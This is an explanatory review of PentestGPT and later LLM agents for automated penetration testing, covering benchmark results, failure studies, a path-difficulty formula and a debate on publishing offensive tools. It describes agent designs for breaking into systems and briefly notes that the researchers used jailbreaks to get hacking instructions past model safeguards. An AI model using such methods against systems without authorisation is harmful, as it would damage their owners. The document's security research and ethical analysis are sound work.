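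The program had memorised the one attack that worked, while the expert lost points by examining the network first, as any tester must on an unfamiliar network. The program's win therefore did not show greater skill. The researchers acknowledged that their program would do badly as soon as the network changed, and that building enough practice networks to train it properly would be very expensive. They proposed that language models could help by writing practice scenarios and suggesting first moves on unfamiliar networks. In their plan for a larger automated system, PentestGPT would guide each step.

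### What plain language models could do

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) first measured how well ordinary chatbots could do penetration testing. They chose 13 deliberately vulnerable machines from two training sites, Hack The Box and VulnHub, and split the break-ins into 182 subtasks so that a model got credit for partial progress. Certified penetration testers carried out the model's instructions, even when they could see a mistake, and typed the results back in.

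GPT-4 broke into five machines, Google's Bard into two and GPT-3.5 into one. None broke into either of the two hard machines. The models were good at individual steps, such as running standard security tools, interpreting the output and spotting flaws in source code.

The models did badly at keeping track of a long test, and lost context was the most common cause of failure. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The GPT-4 versions of the time could hold 8,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output of a single security tool could run to thousands. As earlier text dropped out, the model could no longer use what it had found.

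The models also fixed on whatever had come up most recently, pursuing it to the end and neglecting other ways into the system, so a larger context window would not have solved the whole problem. All three kept recommending brute-force password guessing, which was rarely useful.

### A task tree and three modules

PentestGPT divides the work much as a human team does, with a leader who keeps the overview and junior testers who handle the details. It has three modules, each with its own separate conversation with the language model:

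- **Reasoning:** This module keeps a "task tree", an outline of what the tester has tried, what came of it and what remains to do. After each step it updates the outline, checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, and picks the most promising task.
- **Generation:** This module starts a new conversation for each task and turns the task into exact instructions. The details therefore don't crowd out the overall plan.
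- **Parsing:** This module shortens tool output, web pages and source code before the other modules read them.

A person still carried out every instruction and reported the result. The person could also question the plan or correct the tree.

Breaking into one of the VulnHub machines required combining weaknesses in two services. GPT-4 on its own found the weakness in one service but never connected it with the other. PentestGPT examined both services, found that they gave access to the same files, and completed the break-in.

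The reasoning module contributed most. The full PentestGPT completed 138 subtasks, compared with 115 without the parsing module and only 74 without the reasoning module, fewer than GPT-4 completed alone.

### How large was the gain?

The paper's main comparison gives these totals:

| System | Machines broken into (of 13) | Subtasks completed (of 182) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 42 (23%) |
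| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 (48%) |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 50 (27%) |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 | 138 (76%) |

In the abstract, Deng and colleagues report a 228.6% increase over GPT-3.5, which corresponds to 138 subtasks against 42. This compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 alone, so much of the increase comes from the better model. PentestGPT's gain over the same model used alone is 58.6% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 95 subtasks for GPT-4 alone, which would reduce the gain to 45%.

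The project's website, *PentestGPT* (2024), shows the same 228.6% next to completion rates of 35% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for PentestGPT. Those rates don't match the paper's counts. They also give an increase of 128.6%, not 228.6%, because 80 is 2.286 times 35.

The team also tested PentestGPT on ten machines then active on Hack The Box, with five attempts at each. The paper gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places, but the results for individual machines support five. Model fees for all ten machines totaled $131.50. PentestGPT also solved 9 of 21 challenges in a capture-the-flag contest, where finding a hidden string proves a break-in. That score would have placed it 24th of 248 teams, but the contest dated from 2021 and the team again allowed five attempts at each challenge.

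PentestGPT attracted wide interest, collecting more than 6,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in 12 months, although a star is only a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone ran the tool. At the 2024 USENIX Security conference, it won one of five Distinguished Artifact Awards among 142 artifacts (the code and data that accompany papers). The award is good evidence that the team shared and documented its work well, but it doesn't show how much the design improved on plain GPT-4.

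### Why later agents still failed

By 2026, many other groups had built similar systems, and most of the newer ones ran without a person carrying out the steps. In a February 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues tested five systems, including the original PentestGPT, and examined 200 failed runs. Two researchers sorted the failures independently and then settled their disagreements.

In 42% of the failures, the agent identified the right approach but could not carry it out because it lacked a tool or sufficient knowledge of the technique, used the wrong command format, or misread the output. Better engineering can reduce such failures. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the missing tool instructions, its success rate on a set of web challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

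In the other 58%, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but planned badly. Some agents forgot passwords they had found earlier. Others committed too early to one line of attack, or kept gathering information and never used it. Planning failures were most common in long tasks. On a practice network where a break-in took five to ten linked steps, 79% of failures persisted even with better tools.

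Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to the agents' inability to judge how hard a task was while they were working on it. An agent that can't tell whether success is 3 steps away or 30 has no good basis for deciding when to stop. When the researchers added difficulty estimates, the rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of tool failures stayed the same. This supports their explanation, though it doesn't rule out other causes for the failures that remained.

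The differences between the five systems shrank when all of them ran on newer models. The researchers describe many of the systems' features as "workarounds for 2023-era model limitations", including the way their own first PentestGPT summarised text to fit a small context window.

In their other tests, the original PentestGPT running on the newer GPT-5.2 solved 53% of the web challenges and broke into 8 of the 13 benchmark machines. GPT-5.2 with only a command line and simple instructions solved 54% and also broke into 8. The original design had helped GPT-4 substantially, but it added almost nothing to GPT-5.2, which was released more than two and a half years later.

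### Knowing when to give up

The second version, PentestGPT v2, has ready-made connections to 38 security tools and a memory outside the model's context window. It also scores the difficulty of each possible path:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something the agent has confirmed, such as a working password. C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate on that path so far.

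The agent gathers more information when a path's difficulty score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the language model decides. Suppose a path has the most steps left (H = 1), is supported only by a guess (E = 0.3), and has a 20% success rate, with 40% of the context window in use. Its difficulty is 0.75, so the agent looks for more evidence before attacking. If a path still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops it, but may return if it later finds passwords that could help.

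In a small trial, the model's estimates of the number of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but it ranked paths from short to long fairly well. The system therefore uses the estimates only to compare the lengths of paths.

The scoring led the new version to switch paths after an average of 5.1 steps, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. On one hard machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never looked for another way in. The new version changed its approach and took over the machine.

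The researchers compared the new system with four others on 104 web challenges from the security company XBOW, the original 13 machines and a practice Windows network of five machines. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.5 in its extended reasoning mode:

| System | Web challenges solved | Machines (of 13) | Network machines (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original PentestGPT | 54% | 7 | 2 |
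| AutoPT | 51% | 8 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 58% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 91% | 12 | 4 |

The 91% is the best of three trials, which averaged 89%. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 solved 85% of the web challenges and did equally well on the other two tests. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 79% and compromised 11 of the 13 machines and three of the five on the network.

The other systems used their own connections to security tools, so the table doesn't show how much of the lead came from better planning. A separate experiment with GPT-5.2 separated the effect of the tool connections from that of planning and memory. Adding the tool connections to the bare model raised its web score from 54% to 68%, but it still compromised only two of the five machines on the network. The planner and the memory each added one more machine, and together they raised the web score to 85%. The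 gains on long attacks therefore came from planning and memory, as expected from the study of failures.

### The case for and against publishing

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) describes how AI that finds security weaknesses could help both defenders and criminals. Organisations could use it to replace some expensive expert testing with much cheaper testing, but malicious users could use it to attack many organisations at once. The experts in the 2021 survey thought AI would help attackers somewhat more than defenders at most stages of an attack.

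In the first PentestGPT paper, Deng and colleagues respond to this concern by acknowledging the risk of misuse. They say they promote ethical guidelines, work with security communities and have added monitoring of how people use the tool. But monitoring is weak protection in an open-source program because a user can change the code. The team also used jailbreaks to get hacking instructions from the models, so the models' own safeguards would probably not have stopped a malicious user either. The February 2026 preprint has no ethics section, although the system it describes is more capable and carries out attacks itself.

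*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a fuller case for building such tools. Attackers can remove a model's safety training, and automation makes it worthwhile to attack small or unusual systems that once took too much effort. Defenders therefore need to use agents to attack their own systems first and learn where a real attack might come from.

That is a good reason to build attacking agents, but not necessarily to publish them. Publication helps defenders most when they can fix a flaw soon after finding it. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues report that robot manufacturers take several years on average to deal with newly found flaws, so a public tool for attacking robots could give attackers a long head start.

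Given the 2026 results, withholding the first PentestGPT would now achieve little, because a newer model does about as well with only a command line as it does with that version. The second version improves the same model's results much more, so the decision to publish it matters more. It is also cheap for attackers and defenders alike, with a median cost of $28.50 per attempt on the five-machine network.

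### Does autonomous testing remain distant?

In the first paper, Deng and colleagues considered human guidance vital because language models made too many mistakes. By August 2026, PentestGPT's default mode ran without human intervention, although the team had written in February that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant".

Their three reasons were that agents struggle to invent new kinds of attack, that defenders can mislead them with decoys, and that they can't sustain a campaign over several weeks. The first reason comes from the team's experiments. The one benchmark machine that PentestGPT v2 failed on used a custom communication system with no public documentation, and the agent gave up after three failed attempts. The agent's difficulty score could not distinguish a hard problem from an entirely new one. The other two reasons are plausible but untested, because the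 benchmarks did not include active defenders or campaigns lasting weeks.

However, from May to August 2025, the team entered the agent in a live Hack The Box competition with 13 new machines and no published solutions. It broke into 10, including all eight rated easy or medium, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The researchers took this as a sign that it was ready for typical company systems, even though they had warned earlier in the paper that benchmark results don't predict overall performance in the real world.

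The statement also became dated quickly. It rests mainly on tests of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers expected that later models might solve some of the problems they classed as hard. Models released later in 2026 are considerably more capable, including at hacking. When Deng and his colleagues called autonomous testing distant, it was arguably already possible for break-ins that rely on known techniques. A complete professional test can also involve deceiving employees and understanding how a particular business works, neither of which their benchmarks measured.
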